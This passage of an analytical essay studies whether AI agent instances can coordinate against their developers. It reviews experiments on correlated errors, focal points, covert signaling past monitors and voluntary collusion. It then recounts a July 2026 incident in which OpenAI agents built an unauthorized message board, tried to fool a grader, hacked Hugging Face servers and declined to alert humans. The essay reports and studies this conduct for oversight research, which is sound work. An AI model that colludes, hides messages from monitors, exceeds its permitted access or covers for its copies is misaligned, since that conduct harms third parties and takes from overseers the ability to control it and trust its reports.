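Existing models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, versus 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their joint errors, versus about 13 percent by chance. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, agreed on 97 percent, and copies of a single model might agree about as often.

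The study also had models grade other models, using the grader's own answers as the key. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake. Graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. Suppose a grader also misses half of the questions another model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. It would pass 30 percent of the other model's wrong answers. A copy that missed 90 percent of the same questions and gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of those would pass 87 percent. This grading involves no preference for the other model, so the overestimates are evidence of shared blind spots.

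However, finding a fault in finished work can be much easier than avoiding it. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, a model shown its own code in a new conversation almost always rated the correct solutions above the faulty ones. The correlation between answers to exam questions may therefore overstate how often one copy would miss a fault in another's work.

A blind spot also does less to help deliberate defection than to let accidental faults through, because an instance that cannot recognize a certain kind of fault will find it hard to introduce one on purpose.

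Using a reviewer from another developer would reduce shared blind spots, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, after accounting for accuracy, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on another. Most of the agreement was also present between models from different developers.

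## Whether isolated instances can coordinate

Instances that pool findings, refuse work together or cover for one another have to make compatible choices. A developer can make this harder by isolating them, so that each works in its own context and cannot message the others. How much isolation lowers the chance of joint defection depends on how much contact the instances need to coordinate.

AI instances can coordinate without any contact if they happen to make matching choices. Instances that work in the same environment can also respond to public traces that others leave there, such as prices or code. If one instance reads another's writing, that writing may carry a hidden meaning. Open messages require the most contact and the least guesswork. The agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, for example, had a message board.

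Experiments on coordination measure three things that are easy to confuse. Some test *ability*, by instructing models to coordinate and counting how often they manage it. Others test *willingness*, by giving models an opportunity to coordinate and watching whether they use it unprompted. The third is *success* at a consequential task, such as getting past real safeguards, which matters most for *p*, the chance that defection succeeds. A model may have the ability to coordinate without the willingness, or the reverse.

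### Matching choices without contact

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they choose the same one. Random choices would match 1 percent of the time. People do much better, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points*. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and they work only if the same option stands out to both players.

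Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored each group by how often two randomly chosen members gave the same answer, divided by the rate expected from random choice. A score of 1 is therefore no better than random, and the maximum on a five-option question is 5. When told to match a partner, a group of large Llama models scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.50 on the Nottingham ones, while people scored 1.85 and 2.18. Large Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. Groups drawn from one family of models matched more often than mixed groups.

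Copies of one model can make the same choice even when nobody asks them to. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. The chance that two randomly chosen agents were both among those 18 is (18 × 17) / (30 × 29), or about 35 percent. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to write short stories without guidance on the subject. Several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

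A human observer may not predict these focal points, because what stands out to a model often differs from what stands out to a person. One of the Nottingham questions offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. When the options were prizes, people trying to match a partner mostly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate. Copies that learned the same associations in training could converge on an option that looks arbitrary to a human monitor. Another copy acting as the monitor would probably find the option as obvious as they did, but it may also share their aims.

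But these focal points are fragile. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose whichever option came first, expecting another model to do the same. This fails when two instances see the options in different orders. More reasoning did not improve matching and sometimes made it worse. On the question about prizes, models matched slightly more often when told simply to pick one (a score of 2.8) than when told to coordinate (2.71), and much less often when told to guess what another model would pick (1.89).

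The questions test the ability to coordinate under favorable conditions, since every player sees the same short list and most of the instructions make clear that players benefit from matching. Instances working on different tasks would first have to notice that they had a choice to match on. They might use a focal point to choose when to act, but they could hardly use one to agree on a plan with several parts.

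### Responding to public traces

Instances without a chat channel can still learn from the results of one another's work, such as shared code or posted prices. A developer cannot hide these from instances that need them to do their jobs.

Anthropic tested this with a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own profit. In the standard version, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, which pushes the price down to cost. The sellers would all earn more if they all kept prices high. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny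 by reading a public listings board.

A posted price shows the other sellers what an agent is doing, and they can respond in the next round without any agreement. But matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than agreed minimum prices, because sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic does not say how far above cost the matched prices were.

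Nobody told these agents to collude, so the game tests their willingness to do so, but they did have instructions to maximize profit. They might be less willing to cooperate against their developer. The agents with a private channel also succeeded at setting a price floor, but the simulated market had no safeguards to defeat.

Instances can also influence one another just by seeing what the majority does. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, later published in *Science Advances*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

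For nearly all of the ten models tested, one formula described the result. Let *m* be the lead of the first option, measured as the share of agents who support it minus the share who support the other. The chance that an agent chooses the first option is then:

½ × [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the researchers call *β* the *majority force*. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

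Suppose 60 percent of agents support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 55 percent, which is below its current share, so the lead tends to shrink. If *β* is 3, the probability is 77 percent and the lead tends to grow. The lead changes from shrinking to growing at *β* = 1. Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, equal to about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, a few holdouts can persist for a very long time.

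The majority force also weakened in larger groups for most models, which limited how many agents could agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, so current models could probably agree in larger groups than these, which date from 2023 and 2024. However, the evidence at the largest sizes is thin. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had only one full run with 1,000 agents.

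This is evidence of what models do unprompted, but choosing a letter that others have chosen is very different from joining a defection. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The agents did not have to divide work, reconcile different information or accept any consequences. The researchers also deliberately chose meaningless options. When they used "yes" and "no" instead, models preferred "yes" so strongly that agents did not reliably follow even a unanimous group. A model with a strong preference for obeying its developer might similarly resist a majority.

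*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up by De Marzo's team, suggests that conformity can still matter when the options mean something. The researchers added agents that always supported one view to a group of 50 ordinary agents, then later removed the added agents. When enough had been added, the group adopted their view and kept it after they were gone. The remaining agents had no memory of earlier rounds and their weights had not changed, but each could see that the others held the new view. Removing the instances that started some misconduct might therefore not stop it if the rest can still see one another doing it.

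### Messages with a hidden meaning

Covert signaling, or steganography, means passing information in text that looks ordinary to an observer. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of the danger for language models, and describes it as a form of deception in which two or more agents communicate without others being able to detect it. Most work since has either given the agents a method in advance or trained them to use one. Instances that have never been in contact would have to arrive at a method independently.

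The philosopher David Lewis analyzed this problem in *Convention* (1969). In a *signaling game*, one player knows something and sends a signal, the other sees only the signal and acts, and both gain if the action fits the facts. In Lewis's example, a watchman hangs lanterns in a church tower to show whether soldiers are coming by land or by sea. One lantern for land and two for sea works as well as the reverse, as long as the watchman and the rider who sees the lanterns use the same code. If each picked one of these codes at random, they would pick the same one half the time.

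People usually solve this by agreeing on a code beforehand. Without an agreement, they need one of the two codes to stand out, so choosing a code is itself a problem of finding a focal point. Copies of a model have an advantage here because if the sender tends to mark messages in a certain way, a receiver with the same weights may tend to interpret the marks correctly. An observer without the same training may see nothing unusual.

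Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether isolated instances of the same model can coordinate in *For Your Eyes Only*, which covered seven models. One instance received two words, learned which was the target and wrote a description of each. A second instance, without access to the first one's context, read the descriptions and had to name the target. The test used 300 word pairs and ran each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time. A pair counted as a success only if the second instance was right both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs.

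In one condition, senders could write anything, and many stated which word was the target. In another, they were told to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice. A small model, GPT-4o mini, then checked the descriptions for obvious signals. In the last column of the table, any attempt it flagged counts as a failure.

| Model | No restriction | Told to hide the signal | After filtering |
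|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Most models became much worse at coordinating when they had to hide it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very little of its ability. The differences came mainly from the models, since the type of word made little difference for most of them. Some of the low scores may understate what a model could do. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its 2,500-token limit reconsidering how to conceal the signal before it finished its descriptions, and it might have succeeded more often with a higher limit.

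However, the 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro probably overstates how well its signals would escape a serious monitor, because GPT-4o mini is a weak model and looked only for explicit signals. Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that a stricter reader might consider some accepted signals obvious.

They also paired models from different families, using 30 word pairs. The receiver identified the target in both rounds between 40 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for copies of the same model. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of copies because the researchers used only word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly read 83 percent of the signals from gpt-oss-120b. A capable model from another family can evidently read many of these signals if it knows they are there.

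The receiver also cannot tell from a signal whether its sender can be trusted. When Shirnin and Kudelya told senders to mislead the receiver, Gemini 3.1 Pro steered its copy to the wrong word on all 30 pairs while hiding its signals. An instance that joined a plan because of a covert message would be relying on the sender to share its aim.

The experiment measures what the instances can do when instructed. Both knew the rules of the game, and the receiver knew that one of the words was the target. In an ordinary deployment, an instance that summarizes a document has no particular reason to look for a message in it. Each round of the game also conveys very little information, since the receiver only has to choose between two words.

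Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) later relaxed some of these conditions in *Who Else Is In?* and found that one of three models with an assigned secret role could often identify an unknown partner in a monitored group conversation without guidance on how to signal.

### Open messages on a private channel

Instances that can write to each other openly don't need a hidden code or a focal point to coordinate. It is still uncertain whether they will use the channel against the interests of the people they work for, and whether they will then do what they agreed to do.

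In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in teams of agents with a shared goal, such as dividing up software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. They gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting collusion, and compared the results with those of the same team without the channel. A language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure collusion in actions, the researchers calculated how much each agent lost by not making its best choice, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if its members lost less on average than the rest of the team.

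Across 19 models, the private channel raised the conversation rating by about 0.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

Even the change in conversation is weak evidence that models are willing to collude. In one exchange, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work, as any good colleague might. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy.

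The researchers found a clearer effect when they ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times instead of 10, with its pairs gaining a significant advantage from the channel. But they had chosen this model for the longer test because it showed a large effect in the first test, so the result does not establish how common such behavior is. When they compared model sizes, larger models tended to show less unprompted collusion in their actions.

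To test the ability to collude, the researchers told the pair in another set of teams to maximize its joint reward. Both the conversation rating and the pair's advantage rose in most models, but agents that planned to collude often chose actions that did not serve the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this *collusion on paper*. Pairs running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they were allowed to choose first, because they didn't take the better options open to them.

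The success of colluding agents also depended on their roles. In the simulated hospitals, groups told to collude achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that distributed shared supplies. Groups of only ordinary departments had fewer useful actions available, however well they communicated. A developer can therefore limit what a group achieves by restricting a few powerful roles, even if it cannot stop the instances from communicating.

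Most models tested accepted a secret channel when offered one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, had agents play games against one another and offered some of them a private channel to a partner of their choice. The offer stated that the channel was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the researchers described the same channel neutrally, Claude accepted every time and Qwen accepted 58 percent of the time.

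One unwilling model can still prevent a partnership. The channel opened only if the chosen partner also agreed, and Claude refused every such invitation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often chose Claude, so only 30 percent of the offers GPT-4.1 accepted and 23 percent of those DeepSeek-R1 accepted led to a working channel. Among copies that share a disposition, a developer gets this protection only if that disposition is to refuse.

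The experiment measures how willing agents are to acquire a means of colluding, which is a smaller step than defecting. The agents were playing to win, and the people running the game had offered them the channel. Most models accepted the channel at the same rate when the instruction to maximize survival and points was removed, though DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 68 percent. In the games that followed, pairs of small open-weight models with working channels coordinated against the other players and outscored them. Their success in a game does not show that they could succeed against a developer's monitoring.

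### How coordination affects the chance of success

Suppose two instances have to act at the same time, and there are 32 times they could choose. If they both act then, the plan has a 20 percent chance of success, and otherwise it fails. The second instance is willing to take part half the time. The first instance's chance of successful defection is therefore:

*p* = 0.2 × 0.5 × chance that they choose the same time

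With covert signaling, the pair could identify one of the 32 times using five binary signals. If the two rounds in Shirnin and Kudelya's game were independent, a model that succeeded on 92 percent of word pairs would be right in about 96 percent of single rounds and would get all five signals across about 80 percent of the time. A model that succeeded on 37 percent of pairs would be right in about 61 percent of single rounds and would get all five across only 8 percent of the time.

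| How the instances choose a time | Chance that they match | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3% | 0.3% |
| Covert signals, as accurate as Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8% | 0.8% |
| Focal point, matched as often as the branch names | 35% | 3.5% |
| Covert signals, as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 8% |
| Open messages | 100% | 10% |

The developer's offer of 5 in the running example is enough in the first three rows but not in the last two. A weak signaler would do better to pick the most obvious time than to send a covert message. Isolation lowers *p* only from 10 to 8 percent for a strong signaler, so the developer would gain little by blocking open messages if the instances could still read one another's text.

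The experiments give some basis for estimating the chance of matching, but almost none for the other two numbers. They did not measure how often a copy would be willing to join a defection or how often a coordinated attempt would get past real safeguards. Both matter as much as the ability to communicate. If the second instance were willing only a quarter of the time, *p* would be at most 5 percent even with open messages, and the offer would again be worth at least as much as defecting.

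## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident shows about agents acting together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to communicate, organized themselves and broke into another company's systems. Nobody had told them to work together. The incident is some evidence of how willing instances are to join a group that is breaking its developer's rules, and of what such a group can achieve against real defenses.

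Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

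### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks starting July 7. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

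Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw gave no access to the flag. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 percent, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Late on July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

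Within hours the group had a general way to work out the flags, but its members were reluctant to use it. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. So they looked for a way to fool the grader. On July 11, hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

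As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out at the start. Instead, hundreds of copies spent days acting on the same mistaken belief. A model decides whether to defect based on the payoff it expects, so a developer could calculate the true payoff and still fail to predict what the model would do.

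The agents' similarity seems to have helped them find and understand one another. When one agent founded the main message board, it didn't know that other agents had started a separate one about five hours earlier. Two agents later independently came up with the idea of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Agents also understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

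### How many agents joined the attack

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack. This rate is much higher than the experiments on collusion would suggest, but it depends heavily on which agents one counts.

For the earlier plan in which two instances have to act together, *p* with open messages is 20 percent multiplied by the chance that the second instance takes part. The table gives three estimates of that chance based on the incident. The last row assumes that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

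| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack | *p* in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The 533 already on the board | over 90% | over 18% |
| All of the roughly 1,200 that used the board | about 58% | about 12% |
| All those that OpenAI started on the test | at most 3.5% | at most 0.7% |

The developer's offer of 5 is enough only in the last row. That row is too optimistic because most of the agents never found the board, so they never had the chance to refuse. The first row is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary deployment. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 90 percent figure therefore comes from agents that had already broken the rules together for hours, and some of them may have joined the attack only briefly.

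The agents influenced one another's decisions to take part. Participation rose rapidly from about 20 percent after one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face and another posted instructions for doing the same. Many seem to have waited for evidence that the attack could work. A developer that measured willingness before such a breakthrough would have greatly underestimated how willing the agents were to join.

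Most agents joined for reasons related to their own tasks. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not have time to check its work closely. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have more than one motive.

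Agents can evidently form a group without much loyalty to each other if they all need the same thing. A way to fool the grader would have helped every agent on the board, and one agent using it would have taken nothing from the others. So each agent could count the whole benefit as its own, as instances with a shared aim about the world would, even if it cared only about passing its own test.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another noticed that someone had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be an attack and decided to stay out of it. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

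No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been only about 5 percent. But the agents had no obvious person to contact, so their silence is weak evidence of how instances would behave if their developer gave them an easy way to report one another.

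### Division of labor

About ten hours after the board's first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. The founder handed over its notes. The new agent observed that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to others. While active, it sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

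This coordinator played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents, including the first to run commands on the company's servers, took over and assigned agents to different parts of the attack.

Copies can end up choosing the same role, but these agents divided the work using differences in their tasks, starting times and remaining budgets. Agents with large budgets coordinated projects or became recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments.

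The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and triggered an action. Nineteen agents then began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

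It is unclear how much the coordinators contributed. The investigators identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped running by early July 12. Activity then fell sharply, but a large share of the other agents had stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators do not know. The drop therefore does not show that the group depended on its coordinators.

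### Sacrifice and self-interest

Agents often took part in experiments that could ruin their own task but might teach the others something. Early on July 9, one agent agreed to test whether it could force its own environment to restart. It promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

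Some agents needed persuasion. One had agreed to an experiment but tried to delay it for two hours. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent then decided to keep its promise, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large budget left also gave in to pressure, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

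Agents that made such sacrifices may have given up very little. Many had seen a flag they were not supposed to have and believed the grader would fail them for it. Suppose an agent values passing its task at 1 and has a 2 percent chance of passing. By giving up that chance, it would lose 0.02 in expected value. If its experiment would raise the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each, their combined expected gain would be 5. The agent would therefore volunteer if it valued another agent's success at more than 0.4 percent of its own. If it had a 90 percent chance of passing, the threshold would be 18 percent.

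One agent's behavior fits this calculation well. It was the first to propose a kind of experiment that might reveal how grading worked, and several others then ran versions of it at their own risk. The first agent deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its own work. It was more than 90 percent confident in the approach it already had, and it thought a more ambitious version of the experiment would help only in the remaining few percent of cases and might carry a risk of over 20 percent to its own task.

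If other instances reason the same way, a developer could make self-sacrifice less common by offering each instance a reward it could lose. This might weaken a group even if the reward were too small to persuade every member to cooperate. But a single agent's decision is weak evidence for such a policy, and an instance that cares only about a shared aim would have little reason to protect its own reward.

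The investigators also noticed no free-riding, in which an agent would work only on its own task while encouraging others to do the research that everyone needed. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction concentrated on those tasks, but most shared their discoveries freely. Explicit trades of help between agents were rare.

This is surprising, because agents that had done nothing to find a general way to fool the grader could still have used it. Economists would expect selfish agents to contribute too little here. However, the investigators searched all the transcripts for agents helping their peers but ran no similar search for free-riding. They could easily have missed an agent that read the board and contributed nothing, since the transcripts often run to millions of tokens and inaction leaves little in them to notice.

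### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the grading process. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so only other agents can learn how the submission was handled and use that knowledge. In terms of coalition value, an agent working alone gets nothing from testing the grading process this way, however capable it is.

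The results were modest. Early experiments showed little except that the method could work, and many further attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, after several agents gave technical help, one experiment revealed a small detail of how the grader ran. The group also built shared tools and prepared altered versions of some test programs, but the investigators never saw the group put the altered programs into use.

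The group did not achieve its goal of finding a general way to fool the grader during the period the investigators studied. The investigators found it hard to say how much the coordination had helped with that goal and how much had been a distraction. The attack on Hugging Face did serious damage without giving the agents what they wanted, so an attempt to defect can be harmful even when the agents have little to gain.

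No one ran a controlled comparison either. To measure what coordination added, investigators would have to give the same tasks and budgets to agents that could not communicate. They could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

The attack may have depended less on a group than its scale suggests. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to one instance of the research model. Wijk and colleagues credit one agent with finding the credentials and the first way to extract data, and another with first running commands on the servers. Even on their account, a few agents made the decisive discoveries. The hundreds that followed made the attack broader and probably faster, but the evidence does not show whether those few could have carried it out without them.

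The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the attack until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

Conflicts wasted some of the group's effort. Agents ignored one another's requests to wait, and one found that somebody had overwritten its work despite such a request. Agents also spread false alarms and bad forecasts. After two waves of unexplained restarts, one agent wrongly predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans.

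The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they largely delegated the analysis behind all of these findings to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The instances made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the agents look better coordinated and less deceptive than they were.

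GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed transcripts of the attack and had also taken part in it, so in some cases it was reviewing the conduct of its own copies. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The instance that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another instance to look again, it suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too concerning. The investigators noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The two instances' responses could reflect poor judgment, leniency toward similar agents or deliberate cover, and the reviews alone are not enough to tell which.

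### How far the incident generalizes

Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most agents in ordinary use can complete their tasks and would have less reason to look for help. But real work also includes broken tools, missing files and requests that nobody can fulfill, and a developer cannot remove all of these.

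Some of the agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's commercial products allow, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. A test that stops each agent after an hour might therefore miss coordination that would begin after a day.

OpenAI had turned off many of its usual protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. If joining an attack became 100 times less likely, about 5 of the 533 agents already on the board would have joined, and *p* in the two-instance example would fall from 18 percent to 0.18 percent.

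That is a large effect, but it may not carry over to a group. The figure measures a model's tendency to compromise systems, and an instance might behave differently after seeing hundreds of others do so. The 100-fold fall was also the largest across the setups, not the average. Even if only 0.9 percent of 10,000 instances took part, they would form a group of 90 if they could find one another.

A developer would also learn little from the improvement about a model that follows the rules only until it has a good chance to defect. The standing instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds, seem to work on a model that breaks rules because it is stuck. But a model with a settled aim of its own could follow them during a test and ignore them later.

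Better monitoring would have reduced the agents' chances too. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using the internal service as an improvised message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The incident therefore shows what a group of agents could do against a developer that had missed or misjudged several warnings, so it is a poor basis for estimating *p* when the developer responds to warnings.

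Training probably made the agents more willing to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents began to use improvised channels instead, and training reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

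This makes the incident weaker evidence that any capable model would organize itself in the same way. It does not mean the behavior is limited to one prototype, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and developers have strong reasons to train models to work in teams. Anderson expects developers to do more of this training.

Training may also explain why the board came back. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents re-created their message board after OpenAI had deleted it and rebuilt the system. OpenAI started the new runs after the deletion, and the agent that founded the main board appears to have come up with the idea independently. The agents probably re-created the board because of a tendency in the model's weights, not because a group with a plan had survived. Deleting messages would not remove such a tendency, but retraining might.

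The agents had the narrow aim of passing a test, and when they tried to hide their actions, it was almost always from an automated check rather than a person. Their behavior was closer to context-dependent misalignment than to the pursuit of a hidden long-term goal. A group of agents with such a goal would have more reason to hide from humans, and its members might accept greater sacrifices. The group would also have to coordinate much more discreetly than these agents did, which might keep it small.

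Anderson argues that future groups will tend to have more ambitious aims, because agents with such aims need more resources and so are more likely to get stuck and seek help, and because efforts to break up these groups will leave the most persistent ones. The incident only partly supports this argument. The agents looked for one another mostly after getting stuck, but they kept the same aim of passing the test over several days together.

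### Two similar incidents

On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, writes that OpenAI's agents appeared to be taking a test of web research and used public wikis to work on it together. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages to one German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names they gave themselves. They shared test answers and discussed how to get around restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers later found the agents' activity on at least 12 more websites.

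The wiki messages suggest that agents also communicate without permission outside hacking tests. These agents seem to have coordinated more loosely than those on the July board. The wiki received about five messages per name, though one agent may have used several names, while the July board received nearly 60 messages and files per agent. Sharing answers also requires less cooperation than assigning roles or risking one's own task, since each agent can benefit immediately from what it reads.

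The other incident occurred between July 25 and 28, 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says it had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and none caused any known harm.

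According to Anderson, instances of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. OpenAI's training alone therefore cannot explain why instances in separate runs work together, although Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork similarly. The AISI runs involved far fewer agents and showed no sign of a group as large as the one in July. But they show that instances run separately, even at different times, are not isolated if they can all write to the same public website.

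## Why joint defection can fail

Every instance that joins a group adds to what the group can do, but it could also report the others or make a mistake that ends the effort for all of them. An estimate of what the group could gain by defecting will be too high if it counts only what each instance adds.

### How secrets leak

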